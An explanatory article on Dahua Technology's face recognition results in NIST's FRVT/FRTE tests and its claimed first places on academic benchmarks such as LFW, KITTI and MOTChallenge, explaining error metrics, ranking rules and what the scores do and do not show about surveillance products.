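# Dahua Technology in NIST face recognition tests and academic computer-vision benchmarks

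## How NIST tests face recognition algorithms

Dahua Technology, founded in 2001 and based in Hangzhou, is a partly state-owned Chinese manufacturer of video surveillance equipment. Since October 2019 it has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports of US goods, software and technology need a licence. Both before and after it was listed, Dahua submitted face recognition algorithms to the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of the Commerce Department.

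Many surveillance systems now include software that identifies faces, and buyers cannot easily check how well it works, which gives camera makers a reason to submit their algorithms to NIST. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, describes them as free, open to developers worldwide and protective of developers' intellectual property. NIST says the tests are meant to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use the technology, but a good result also helps to sell products. *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*, an October 2025 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, calls the leaderboards "a key source of marketing validation" for companies that time launches and accuracy claims to new results.

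### From submission to score

NIST tests two tasks separately. In 1:1 verification, the algorithm decides whether two photos show the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. In 1:N identification, the algorithm searches a database of N enrolled people for the person in a photo, as when police try to identify a suspect.

To enter, a developer signs a participation agreement, wraps its software in a C++ interface that NIST publishes, runs it through a validation package, encrypts the result and gives NIST a download link. These steps come from *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, NIST's instructions for a related video test. NIST receives a compiled library, which it can run but does not examine to see how it works. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) therefore gives error rates for each 1:N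 algorithm but does not explain how any of them works.

NIST runs the developer's software library on its own computers. The library turns each photo into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the system treats the photos as showing the same person. NIST publishes the error rates beside the developer's name.

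NIST sequesters the test photos, meaning it never shares them with developers, so that nobody can train or tune an algorithm on them. This also resembles real use, since a company that sells face recognition often has no access to its customers' images.

Most of the photos come from visa and immigration applications, border crossings, arrests and criminal investigations. Critics object to their use in testing. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) describes the photo sets that NIST used for 1:1 tests in March 2020, but gives their sizes only as orders of magnitude.

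| Image set | What the photos are | Images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Frontal portraits of people of all ages from more than 100 countries, many of them photos of paper prints | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Application | Frontal portraits of adults from more than 100 countries, all taken live | 1 million | 1 million |
| Border crossing | Hurried photos of travellers, some badly lit or partly cropped | 1 million | 1 million |
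| Mugshot | Roughly frontal photos of adults in the United States | 1 million | 1 million |
| "Wild" | Press-style photos with varied poses and partly hidden faces | 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Child exploitation | Images of children from ongoing criminal investigations | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The sets differ greatly in difficulty. Border photos are taken by an attendant who points a camera at a traveller under time pressure, and the eyes in them are on average 38 pixels apart, compared with 113 in the mugshots. The mugshots also span 17 years, so NIST can measure how accuracy falls as people age. NIST tests algorithms on the child exploitation images infrequently, and many algorithms have no result for them.

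None of these sets contains footage from cameras mounted on ceilings or lamp posts, the kind Dahua is best known for. The wild photos come closest because their poses vary, but they are photographs, not video. The 1:N test of 2021 used frontal and profile mugshots, webcam photos, immigration application portraits, immigration lane photos and photos from traveller kiosks. NIST has a separate test for video of people who are not cooperating with the camera.

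### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A 1:1 algorithm can go wrong by rejecting two photos of the same person or by accepting photos of two different people. For a threshold T, the rates of these errors are:

- **False non-match rate:** FNMR(T) = same-person pairs scoring below T ÷ all same-person pairs
- **False match rate:** FMR(T) = different-person pairs scoring T or higher ÷ all different-person pairs

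Suppose an algorithm scores 10,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 1 million pairs of photos of different people, giving each pair a score from 0 to 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 60 | 100 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 70 | 300 | 3% | 10 | 0.001% |

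Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 removes 990 false matches, but the system then fails to recognise 250 more people. A seller could truthfully say that the same algorithm recognises 99.5% of genuine pairs, or 97%, and neither figure means much without the corresponding false match rate.

NIST deals with this by fixing the false match rate first. It sets the threshold T = Q(1 − FMR), where Q is the quantile function of the scores of all the different-person pairs. In the example, an FMR of 0.001% puts the threshold at the tenth-highest score among the million different-person pairs. NIST then reports the FNMR at that threshold. Every algorithm gets its own threshold, so it doesn't matter if one developer scores from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000.

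Measuring a very low false match rate requires many comparisons between photos of different people. With only a million comparisons, a rate of one in a million would rest on a single false match. NIST therefore made on the order of 10 billion such comparisons for visa photos. It had only on the order of 10,000 same-person visa pairs, so small differences in FNMR between the leading algorithms reflect results on a modest number of photos.

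A threshold that gives one false match rate in the test may give a different rate in use. Grother showed this for an Innovatrics algorithm, with a threshold nominally set for about one false match in 33,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported such gaps again in the September 2026 results.

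For 1:N searches, the false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return someone. As in 1:1 tests, changing the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other, but a large database makes the task much harder because each search compares a face with millions of others, any of which could be a lookalike.

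In their 2021 report, Grother and colleagues ran 331,201 searches for people who were absent from a database of 12 million, which comes to almost 4 trillion comparisons if the algorithm checks every entry. They calculated that an algorithm that returns a wrong person in 1 search in 400 would make only about 828 errors, or roughly one false match in 5 billion comparisons.

How the customer plans to use the search therefore matters a lot. In an investigation, the system can return a ranked list without a threshold, and a human reviews the candidates. With good portraits, the best algorithms of 2021 failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of these searches. In what NIST calls "lights-out" identification, nobody reviews the list, so the threshold has to keep wrong names out. When NIST allowed a false positive in only 1 search in 1,000, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and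 5% of enrolled people, and the other leading ones missed more than 8%. Error rates were higher still with poor photos, often exceeding 20% on images from traveller kiosks even for the more accurate algorithms.

### The rules behind the rankings

Several rules shaped what a reader saw in the tables between 2019 and 2021, when Dahua was an active participant.

From December 2020, NIST accepted only one 1:N algorithm per developer every four calendar months. By mid-2021 the same limit applied to 1:1 algorithms, according to a repost of NIST's programme page titled *New Report on Face Recognition Identification for Paperless Travel and Immigration*. Such a limit reduces the load on NIST's computers and makes it harder for developers to use the published scores to tune their algorithms, by trial and error, to photos they have never seen.

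In its 1:1 report, NIST listed only two algorithms per developer. When a company with two entries submitted a third, NIST dropped an older one from the current report, but its results stayed in the archived editions. The 1:N report listed up to ten algorithms per developer.

The order of the 1:1 leaderboard came from adding up ranks. From September 2019, NIST ranked every algorithm by FNMR on four tests and put the one with the lowest total first:

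- visa photos, at an FMR of 0.000001
- visa-type portraits against border photos, at an FMR of 0.000001
- mugshots taken at least 14 years apart, at an FMR of 0.00001
- wild photos, at an FMR of 0.00001.

This favoured algorithms that did well in every category. In the March 2020 results, for example, the Chinese developer Yitu had the lowest error rate on visa photos but came 34th on mugshots and 77th on wild photos. A company that leads one category and the company with the lowest total can both claim to be first in the world.

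Adding up ranks also has a weakness, because a rank does not show how far apart two algorithms are. On wild photos in March 2020, the algorithm in 5th place had an FNMR of 2.76% and the one in 50th place had 2.99%, a difference of about two photo pairs in a thousand. But on visa photos, the error rate doubled between 1st place (0.26%) and 10th (0.53%). It is therefore usually better to compare error rates, and a claim about a rank needs to include at least the date, the image set and the false match rate.

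The four-month limit still applies to both 1:1 and 1:N, according to the programme's home page, NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated in April 2025), though NIST reserves the right to change it. The page contains no rule on how many algorithms NIST lists per developer or how it orders the leaderboard, so the rules of 2019 to 2021 may not apply to today's tables. The tests have also changed. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a developer's commentary on the results as of 19 October 2026, lists six 1:1 scenarios, and companies now commonly report a separate rank for each.

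### What a listing means

NIST does not approve the algorithms it tests. The 2020 and 2021 reports both include a disclaimer that naming a product does not imply that NIST recommends it, endorses it or considers it the best available. In the 2026 talk, Grother described the tests as neither certification nor procurement.

The entries are also mostly prototypes. Grother and colleagues say the 1:N algorithms came from the research and development laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. A company may later put the same algorithm in a product, or a smaller and faster version, or a different one. NIST tests the library on photos it already holds, so the result does not cover the camera, its lens, or the mounting position and threshold the customer chooses. A Dahua algorithm's score is therefore good evidence of what Dahua's researchers could do at that date, but weaker evidence of how any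 particular Dahua camera performs.

### The programme since 2023

In 2023 NIST split FRVT in two, as Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reported. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) took over the tests of who is in a photo, including 1:1 and 1:N. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) took over tests of other properties, such as a photo's quality, the age of the person in it, or whether it blends two faces into one. The procedures for taking part stayed the same.

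The tests are ongoing but have been interrupted several times. NIST closed all tracks to new algorithms in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2025 it paused them again, until 8 September, to upgrade its computers and bring in new image sets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. The US government shutdown stopped the tests again that October, and NIST processed no submissions during it.

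By January 2026 the work had resumed. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that one company's algorithm rose from 289th to 178th place in a single category of the 1:1 results dated 23 January, an indication of how long the table has become. NIST was still publishing results for both tasks in September. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reports that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, rose up the leaderboard in that month's 1:N results.

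NIST's latest change requires developers new to 1:N to reach a minimum accuracy in 1:1 first, as Singal (2026) reported on 15 October in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. In September 2019, NIST already required 1:N participants to show high accuracy in 1:1 first (NIST, 2019).

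## Dahua's results in the NIST tests

Dahua's best-documented results come from dahua-003 and dahua-004, two 1:1 algorithms it submitted in the second half of 2019. In NIST's table of March 2020, dahua-004 made fewer errors than most of the 207 algorithms, though it did not come first in any category. In August 2020, Dahua ranked third overall. Its 1:N algorithms also did well but ranked lower. The latest Dahua entry with a known date is from December 2020, and Dahua did not enter NIST's 2024 video test, the one that most resembles surveillance camera use.

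### The 1:1 algorithms of 2019

Dahua had taken part before it submitted these two. When NIST added dahua-003 to its results in September 2019, the release notes listed Dahua among the returning developers. Dahua is not among the companies listed as additions in the notes for the June and July editions, so its first entry probably appeared in the April 2019 edition or earlier. However, the notes are incomplete, as they never mention the addition of dahua-004, and the exact date and scores of Dahua's first entry are unclear.

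Dahua did not come first in any category in the September 2019 edition, which covered 148 algorithms from about 95 companies. According to Biometric Update's *Yitu and VisionLabs impress in latest NIST facial recognition test results*, Yitu and VisionLabs each came first in three categories, Dahua's rival Hikvision led on wild photos, and EverAI led on the child exploitation images.

NIST validated dahua-003 on 14 August 2019 and dahua-004 on 18 December 2019, about two months after the US government put Dahua on the Entity List. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2020) reports the false non-match rates (FNMR) below for both algorithms in its 1:1 results of 25 March 2020. A lower rate is better.

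| Photos compared | False match rate | dahua-003 | dahua-004 | Lowest FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 1 in 1 million | 0.68% (16th) | 0.58% (11th) | Yitu, 0.26% |
| Mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.56% (25th) | 0.36% (9th) | SenseTime, 0.27% |
| Mugshot, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.62% (16th) | 0.48% (9th) | SenseTime, 0.27% |
| Visa portrait against border photo | 1 in 1 million | 1.13% (41st) | 0.51% (5th) | NtechLab, 0.42% |
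| Wild | 1 in 10,000 | 2.85% (26th) | 2.81% (15th) | Hikvision, 2.71% |

Dahua's results improved in every category in four months. The largest gain was in matching visa portraits to photos taken hurriedly at the border, where the error rate fell by more than half and Dahua rose 36 places. The error rate fell by about a third on ordinary mugshots. It fell only slightly on wild photos, which are taken in uncontrolled conditions, but Dahua still rose 11 places there because many algorithms had almost the same score.

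The mugshot figures are the most reliable because NIST compared on the order of a million same-person pairs, but only about 10,000 for visa photos. If there were exactly 10,000 visa pairs, dahua-004 would have rejected 58 of them, and the algorithms ranked 10th to 15th would have rejected between 53 and 62. Dahua could easily have ranked 10th or 14th instead of 11th with a slightly different set of photos. The gap between Dahua and Yitu, which would have rejected 26 pairs, is much less likely to be due to chance.

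The newer algorithm was also larger and slower. Its data files grew from about 605 to 832 megabytes, and turning a photo into a template took 735 milliseconds on one of NIST's server processors, up from 535. At its peak it used 4.9 gigabytes of memory, and only five algorithms in the table used more. The templates stayed the same size, at 2,048 bytes, and comparing two of them took less than a millionth of a second.

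### How the ranks added up to third place

At the time, NIST ordered its 1:1 leaderboard by adding up each algorithm's rank in four tests. The March 2020 table allows only an approximate version of that calculation, because it gives results for wild images at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of the leaderboard's 1 in 100,000, and for mugshots taken at least 12 years apart instead of 14.

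| Algorithm | Visa | Visa-border | Mugshot, 12+ years | Wild | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Glint (deepglint-002) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 19 |
| VisionLabs (visionlabs-008) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 31 |
| Dahua (dahua-004) | 11 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 40 |
| SenseTime (sensetime-003) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 81 | 90 |
| Dahua (dahua-003) | 16 | 41 | 16 | 26 | 99 |
| Yitu (yitu-003) | 1 | 9 | 25 | 77 | 112 |

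By this count, dahua-004 had the third-lowest sum of all 207 algorithms. SenseTime's algorithm finished far behind, with 90 points to Dahua's 40, because it placed 81st on wild photos. Its error rate there was 3.29%, against Dahua's 2.81%, a difference of about five photo pairs in a thousand. SenseTime's algorithm made about half as many errors as Dahua's on visa photos (0.27% against 0.58%) and also did better on old mugshots.

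Dahua placed high because it had no weak category. Without the wild photos, the order would reverse, with SenseTime's sum dropping to 9, the second-lowest, and Dahua's at 25, the seventh-lowest. A buyer who wanted to check passport photos would have had good reason to prefer SenseTime.

Dahua was officially third on 25 August 2020, behind Deep Glint and VisionLabs, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. Canon's Beijing subsidiary and another Chinese company, Su Zhou NaZhi-TianDi, were fourth and fifth. VisionLabs came first in four categories but ranked below Deep Glint, which was seventh or higher in every category. The article doesn't give a version number for Dahua's algorithm. It may have been dahua-004, since the order of the top three matches the sums from March, but it may also have been a newer version.

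Dahua placed third out of 146 entries on the leaderboard, which counted only each developer's best algorithm. By then, the lowest error rates in the visa and mugshot categories were between 0.25% and 0.35%.

### Telling similar people apart

NIST's main visa test pairs strangers at random, so many pairs are easy to reject, such as an old man and a young woman from different continents. NIST also ran a harder version in which the two strangers had the same sex, age group and country of birth.

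Both versions of the test used a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. dahua-004 rejected 0.19% of genuine pairs in the version with random strangers and 0.45% in the version with similar strangers. Similar strangers get higher scores, so NIST had to raise the threshold to keep the false match rate the same. Most people who walk past a street camera were probably born in the same country, so the version with similar strangers is more realistic for surveillance.

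Other companies' algorithms showed a gap too. SenseTime's error rate rose from 0.05% to 0.21%, and Yitu's from 0.03% to 0.15%. These figures do not show which groups an algorithm confuses most often. NIST published a separate report on that question in December 2019. Grother and colleagues say it covers many of the algorithms in the 1:1 table, but they do not say which. It is not established whether the report covers Dahua's, or whether Dahua took part in NIST's tests on masked faces.

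### Searching a database of 12 million people

Dahua also entered the 1:N test. On 14 December 2020, NIST added results from Dahua as a returning developer, so it had entered at least once before. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, March 2021) includes two Dahua algorithms, dahua_002 and dahua_003. The December results are probably for dahua_003, which is not necessarily the same software as the 1:1 algorithm dahua-003, despite the similar name.

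NIST compared 14 leading algorithms on 12 million mugshots, with false positives limited to 1 in 1,000 searches. Under these conditions, dahua_003 missed more than 8% of enrolled people. Only the algorithms from SenseTime and NEC missed fewer than 8%. The report's summary doesn't include Dahua's exact error rate.

Even this strict setting produces many false alarms when the number of searches is large. If a railway station searched the database for the faces of 50,000 passers-by a day, none of whom were in it, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 50 false alarms daily.

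Another chart in the report ranks 49 algorithms by how often they miss people when NIST allows a false positive in 1 of every 100 searches. Dahua_003 is 15th and dahua_002 is 19th. Dahua ranks 12th among developers, because several have more than one algorithm ahead of dahua_003. This is respectable but clearly weaker than its third place in 1:1 a few months earlier.

The same chart shows two reasons why searches fail, large databases and old photos. In one test, NIST increased the database from 640,000 people to 12 million. In another, it enrolled the earliest photo of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with newer ones taken up to 18 years later. For every algorithm, including both of Dahua's, the age of the photo reduced accuracy considerably more than the size of the database did.

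### Since 2020

It is unclear when Dahua last submitted an algorithm to NIST or whether NIST still lists one. Its latest entry with a known date is the 1:N entry from December 2020. Dahua does not appear in the recent accounts of who leads the tests.

In March 2026 the 1:1 test covered more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate. The American company ROC had just joined them, placing fourth on mugshots and fifth on comparisons between border photos. The list did not include Dahua, nor did it include Deep Glint and VisionLabs, the top two in August 2020. The order changed again in the September 2026 results.

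The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its algorithm was among the top performers in the 1:N tests. SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reports that the company claimed first place in most scenarios and in all the mugshot searches. This is the company's own account, and NIST published new results in September.

The best algorithms have probably become much more accurate since Dahua's 2020 scores. Perala (2024) reported that in March 2024 G42, from the United Arab Emirates, had an FNMR of 0.04% at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and that QazSmartVision and Paravision had 0.05%. At the same false match rate, the best algorithm of March 2020 had 0.27% on mugshots and Dahua's had 0.36%. The 2024 figures may come from a different set of photos, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but an algorithm with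 dahua-004's error rates would be unlikely to rank third today.

### What the scores mean for surveillance cameras

Dahua mainly sells cameras that film people from above or from a distance, whereas NIST's 1:1 and 1:N tests use still photos. Ben Su, a co-founder of AIH Technology, raised this objection to the August 2020 results in a LinkedIn comment that Biometric Update quoted. Su said the photos came from controlled settings, and that algorithms advertised as 99% accurate do much worse on photos taken "in the wild".

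Dahua's results partly support this. The error rate of dahua-004 was 0.36% on mugshots and 2.81% on wild photos, almost eight times as high, even though NIST used a more lenient threshold for the wild photos. However, no algorithm got below 2.71% on that set, and dozens were within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. This suggests that many of the errors come from photos that no algorithm could match, perhaps because they were mislabeled, and that the set is a poor measure of how Dahua compares with its competitors on difficult images.

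The algorithms differed much more in accuracy on the child exploitation images, which show children in all kinds of positions, sometimes lying down or with their faces partly covered. The only Dahua algorithm NIST tested on them, dahua-003, failed to produce a usable template for 22% of the images, compared with 0.02% of the mugshots. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, it missed 63% of the genuine pairs and ranked 49th. The best algorithm, from Paravision, missed 25%. These error rates do not apply to a Dahua camera filming adults on a street, but they show that an algorithm can be nearly perfect on portraits and much less accurate on harder images.

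*NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) lists difficulties that video adds to face recognition, such as heads turned away from the camera, long distances, old cameras, compression and motion blur. But the software also has many frames to choose from and needs only one good view of a face.

NIST tested video separately in the 2024 Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). The software found and followed the people in a video clip and searched for them in a database, usually of still photos. If it lost someone and found them again, it could search several times, and NIST counted a miss only if every search failed. NIST had run a similar test in 2015, so it could compare the best result from each year on the same footage.

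| Scene | People in database | False positives allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 in 18 minutes of video | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 in 48 minutes | 45% | 0% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 in 7,995 minutes | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 in 2,883 minutes | 35% | 5% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 in 600 minutes | 26% | 1% |
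| Television footage | 935 | 100 in 699 minutes | 62% | 20% |

The best software of 2024 was therefore very good at finding people in several of these scenes, including a public space with some old cameras. This weakens the claim that face recognition works only on posed photos. However, the databases held far fewer people than the 12 million in the 1:N test, and results varied a lot between algorithms. In a separate test with a database of 48,000 people, software could recognise cooperative people filmed through a long lens from 300 metres away, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

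Dahua did not take part in NIST's video test, so the test did not measure how often its software misses people on video. Hom and colleagues list 11 developers that did take part, including Idemia, NEC, Innovatrics and ROC. NIST had opened the test to developers worldwide, but most of the companies in its 1:1 table did not enter, including Hikvision and SenseTime, so Dahua's absence is not evidence that its video software was poor.

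The still-photo scores have some relevance to that question. Grother and colleagues note that some applications outside the scope of their 1:N test, such as video, use the same core matching technology. Dahua had solved an important part of the video problem, because dahua-004 matched border photos well. A video system must also detect each face, follow it from frame to frame and pick a good view, and the 1:1 test covers little of this.

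dahua-004 took 735 milliseconds per photo on one core of NIST's server processor, so that core could handle fewer than two faces a second, far too slow for a crowd. A camera system could use faster chips. It could also process only a few frames or run a smaller algorithm, but either change could affect its accuracy. NIST's video test doesn't show whether an algorithm can work accurately at the speed a live crowd requires, because it allowed up to 1.5 seconds of processing per person for each frame.

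The consequences of errors also depend on the operator. Hom and colleagues cite the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Federal Trade Commission said the company's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches and banned it from using the technology for five years. A shop or police force that installs a Dahua system would need to test it with the cameras, watchlist and threshold it intends to use.

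## Dahua on academic leaderboards and in its own marketing

Dahua also competed on public leaderboards, which rank algorithms by their score on a fixed dataset. Between 2016 and 2021 it announced first places in recognising faces, reading text, following pedestrians through video and several other tasks. Its best-known result was a face recognition record in 2016, and other sources confirm the score. Dahua beat the previous best by about one pair of photos in 6,000 and lost the record within months. It cited such results as proof that it led the world and said the technology had gone into its products, but its announcements don't describe any tests of those products.

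### The claimed first places

| Date | Benchmark and task | Dahua's score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW): deciding whether two photos show the same person | 99.78% |
| October 2017 | ICDAR: reading words that a camera happens to capture | 82.76% |
| October 2017 | ICDAR: reading words in images from websites and emails | 97.43% |
| July 2018 | KITTI: finding vehicles in street scenes | 91.48% (moderate difficulty) |
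| August 2018 | Multiple Object Tracking (MOT): following pedestrians through video | 54.1% |
| September 2018 | KITTI scene flow: estimating movement in three dimensions | 7.58% error |
| September 2018 | KITTI optical flow: estimating movement across the image | 5.45% error |
| April 2019 | KITTI semantic segmentation: labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on | Not stated |
| March 2021 | ReCTS: reading single Chinese characters on signs | 97.73% |
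| March 2021 | ReCTS: reading whole lines of text on signs | 96.93% |

Scores on different leaderboards are not comparable. A score of 54.1% led in tracking, while a face recognition system with 99.5% on LFW was well behind the leaders. The two flow results are error rates, so lower is better.

KITTI is a collection of driving scenes filmed in and around the German city of Karlsruhe. In its scene flow test, software estimates how every point in a street scene moves. KITTI's leaderboard, *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015*, counts a pixel as wrong if the estimate is off by at least 3 pixels and at least 5%. Dahua's error rate of 7.58% was half a percentage point lower than the best result still listed there from a paper published by 2018, which supports its claim to first place. Another team reached 6.31% in 2019, and the best entry now has 3.55%. The vehicle detection result comes from Dahua's announcement,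 which Jacob (2018) reprinted in *Dahua Technology’s ARI Method Ranked #1 in the KITTI 2D Object Detection*.

An announcement on SourceSecurity describes the harder of the two ICDAR tasks, which is closer to surveillance because nobody has aimed the camera at the text. The task came from a 2015 competition whose leaderboard stayed open, and Dahua entered two years later. "First place" therefore meant the top of a leaderboard where another team could overtake Dahua at any time.

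Dahua Technology (2018) announced that it took first place in both KITTI flow tests on 25 September 2018, but a list of past successes in Dahua Technology (2019) dates these wins to 2017. Either Dahua led twice or the list is wrong. The list also includes first places in recognising the same pedestrian across different images in 2018 and in a segmentation contest in early 2019, but gives no scores for either.

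The 2021 sign-reading results came about 17 months after Dahua was added to the Entity List, so the listing had not stopped it from competing. Dahua Technology (2021) says its team trained on the benchmark's 20,000 training images, which mostly show restaurant signs, and on artificial images it generated. For whole lines of text, it added three other datasets. The test set had 5,000 images.

Imou, Dahua's smart-home brand, later claimed three more first places on KITTI. Jotup's *IMOU Wins the First Places in KITTI 2D Object Detection (Pedestrian)*, an undated repost, gives its scores as 82.77% for detecting pedestrians, 57.15% for tracking them and 82.08% for tracking cars. The tracking scores use HOTA, which combines how well software finds objects with how well it keeps track of which is which. KITTI adopted HOTA in February 2021, so the announcement is probably later. On KITTI's *Object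 Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)*, the best score for cars had risen to 83.16% by June 2026, and Imou's 82.08% would have ranked 11th.

### How the boards differ from NIST's test

NIST keeps its test photos secret and runs each developer's software itself. On LFW, anyone can download the test photos and the correct answers, and teams report their own results. KITTI and MOTChallenge, the site that runs the tracking test, publish the test images but not the answers. Teams upload their software's output, and a server scores it.

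In both cases a team can study the test images before it submits, combine many models, and let them run for as long as it likes. *WebFace260M* (2021), which introduced another face recognition benchmark, describes NIST's face recognition test as the only existing one with a time limit. MOTChallenge lists a speed for each tracker, but the developers supply that number and the site does not check it.

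Public leaderboards let a university group try an idea and compare it with everyone else's on the same images. *WebFace260M* objects that NIST's limit of one submission every four months stops researchers from testing freely.

That works best when teams also explain their methods, and the boards differ in how much explanation they require. KITTI accepts only new work intended for peer-reviewed publication, and it regularly deletes entries that are still anonymous or have no paper after six months. MOTChallenge is more lenient. MOTChallenge (2018) lists a tracker from October 2018 that has no description or code and scored 54.5%, slightly more than Dahua's.

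Dahua's announcements outline its methods in a sentence or two but name no paper or published code, so other researchers cannot check how Dahua achieved these scores or repeat the work. Dahua's entries no longer appear on KITTI's scene flow board or on the MOTChallenge boards from that period, MOT16 and MOT17. KITTI's deletion rule could explain the absence there, though KITTI does not give a reason.

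### What 99.78% on LFW means

LFW contains 13,233 photos of 5,749 people, collected from the web. The main test uses 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The pairs come in ten sets of 600. Teams test on one set at a time, using the other nine to choose the threshold, and report the average:

accuracy = pairs judged correctly ÷ 6,000

The top systems on the board differ by very few pairs. The scores below for Dahua and its closest competitors come from a copy of the results that the user fanisfun (2017) posted in June 2017. The highest score comes from HyperAI's *Face Recognition On Lfw*, a more recent collection of results, and the lowest comes from Zhou, Cao and Yin (2015).

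| System | Accuracy | Pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2-1 | 99.87% | 8 |
| Ping An and Tencent | 99.80% | 12 |
| Dahua | 99.78% | 13 |
| Baidu and AuthenMetric | 99.77% | 14 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 99.5% | 30 |

Dahua led Baidu and AuthenMetric, which had been on the board since July 2015, by one pair. The copied results give Dahua's accuracy an uncertainty of 0.07 percentage points, or about four pairs, so its lead could easily have been luck. Tencent set a new record in March 2017, according to Biometric Update's *Tencent AI research lab achieves record face recognition rate in MegaFace challenge*. Dahua had held the record for about four months.

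Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the benchmark's own labels. The Labeled Faces in the Wild home page lists seven pairs that are labelled as the same person but show two people, although its text counts only six. The curators have left them in so that new results stay comparable with old ones. A system that judged every pair correctly would therefore have seven answers marked wrong and score 99.88%. If Dahua's system was right about all seven, it made only six real mistakes. By the same assumption, the system with the highest score in the table made only one.

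By 2016, then, LFW could hardly distinguish between good systems. It was also easy in ways that matter for surveillance. Like NIST's main visa test, it pairs strangers at random, whereas a version other researchers built later uses 3,000 pairs of similar-looking people. LFW also has very few children or people over 80, relatively few women, and few photos with poor lighting or extreme poses.

The benchmark also has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so a single false match produces a false match rate of about 0.03%. At that rate, a search of 12 million people, the size of NIST's largest database, would match about 4,000 wrong people.

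Zhou and colleagues' system scored 99.5% on LFW but was still clearly worse than people at recognising faces in a real security application. Dahua's error rate was also higher on harder photos. More than three years after the LFW record, dahua-004 had an error rate of 2.81% on NIST's "wild" set. The photos and thresholds differ, but the LFW score did not predict that result.

LFW's curators say they published it to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". They mention NIST's tests as one resource for such vetting.

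### What 54.1% in tracking means

The tracking result is closer to Dahua's main business. In the MOT challenge, software watches video of pedestrians, draws a box around each person in every frame and gives each person a number that should stay the same throughout. The main score is multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

MOTA = 1 − (missed people + false boxes + identity switches) ÷ all true boxes

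A true box marks one person in one frame. A miss is a true box the software failed to find, a false box contains nobody, and an identity switch occurs when a person's number changes. MOTA can fall below zero if the software makes more errors than there are true boxes, so it is not the share of people tracked correctly.

Dahua's announcement, also published on SourceSecurity, gives the score as 54.1±13.0% on 2 August 2018. The second number is the standard deviation across videos, so the tracker did much better on some scenes than on others. The announcement doesn't say whether Dahua entered MOT16 or MOT17, or how many errors of each kind its tracker made.

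Another team's tracker, HDTR, got the same score on MOT17 and shows what 54.1% can look like. The MOTChallenge table for MOT17 gives these figures, out of 564,228 true boxes:

| Tracker | MOTA | Missed | False boxes | Identity switches | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDTR | 54.1% | 238,818 | 18,002 | 1,895 | 48.4% |
| ISDH_HDAv2 | 54.5% | 207,093 | 46,693 | 3,010 | 65.9% |
| SCOSORT (best in February 2026) | 81.0% | 82,509 | 23,406 | 1,347 | 79.8% |

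HDTR missed about 42% of the boxes. Adding its false boxes and identity switches gives 258,715 errors, or 45.9% of the true boxes, which leaves a score of 54.1%. SCOSORT made fewer than half as many errors. With 54.1%, Dahua would have tied for 49th place on MOT17 in February 2026. On MOTChallenge's MOT16 board, where the best score was 79.1%, it would have been 26th. MOTChallenge is no longer supported and its challenges have moved to Codabench, so newer results may be higher.

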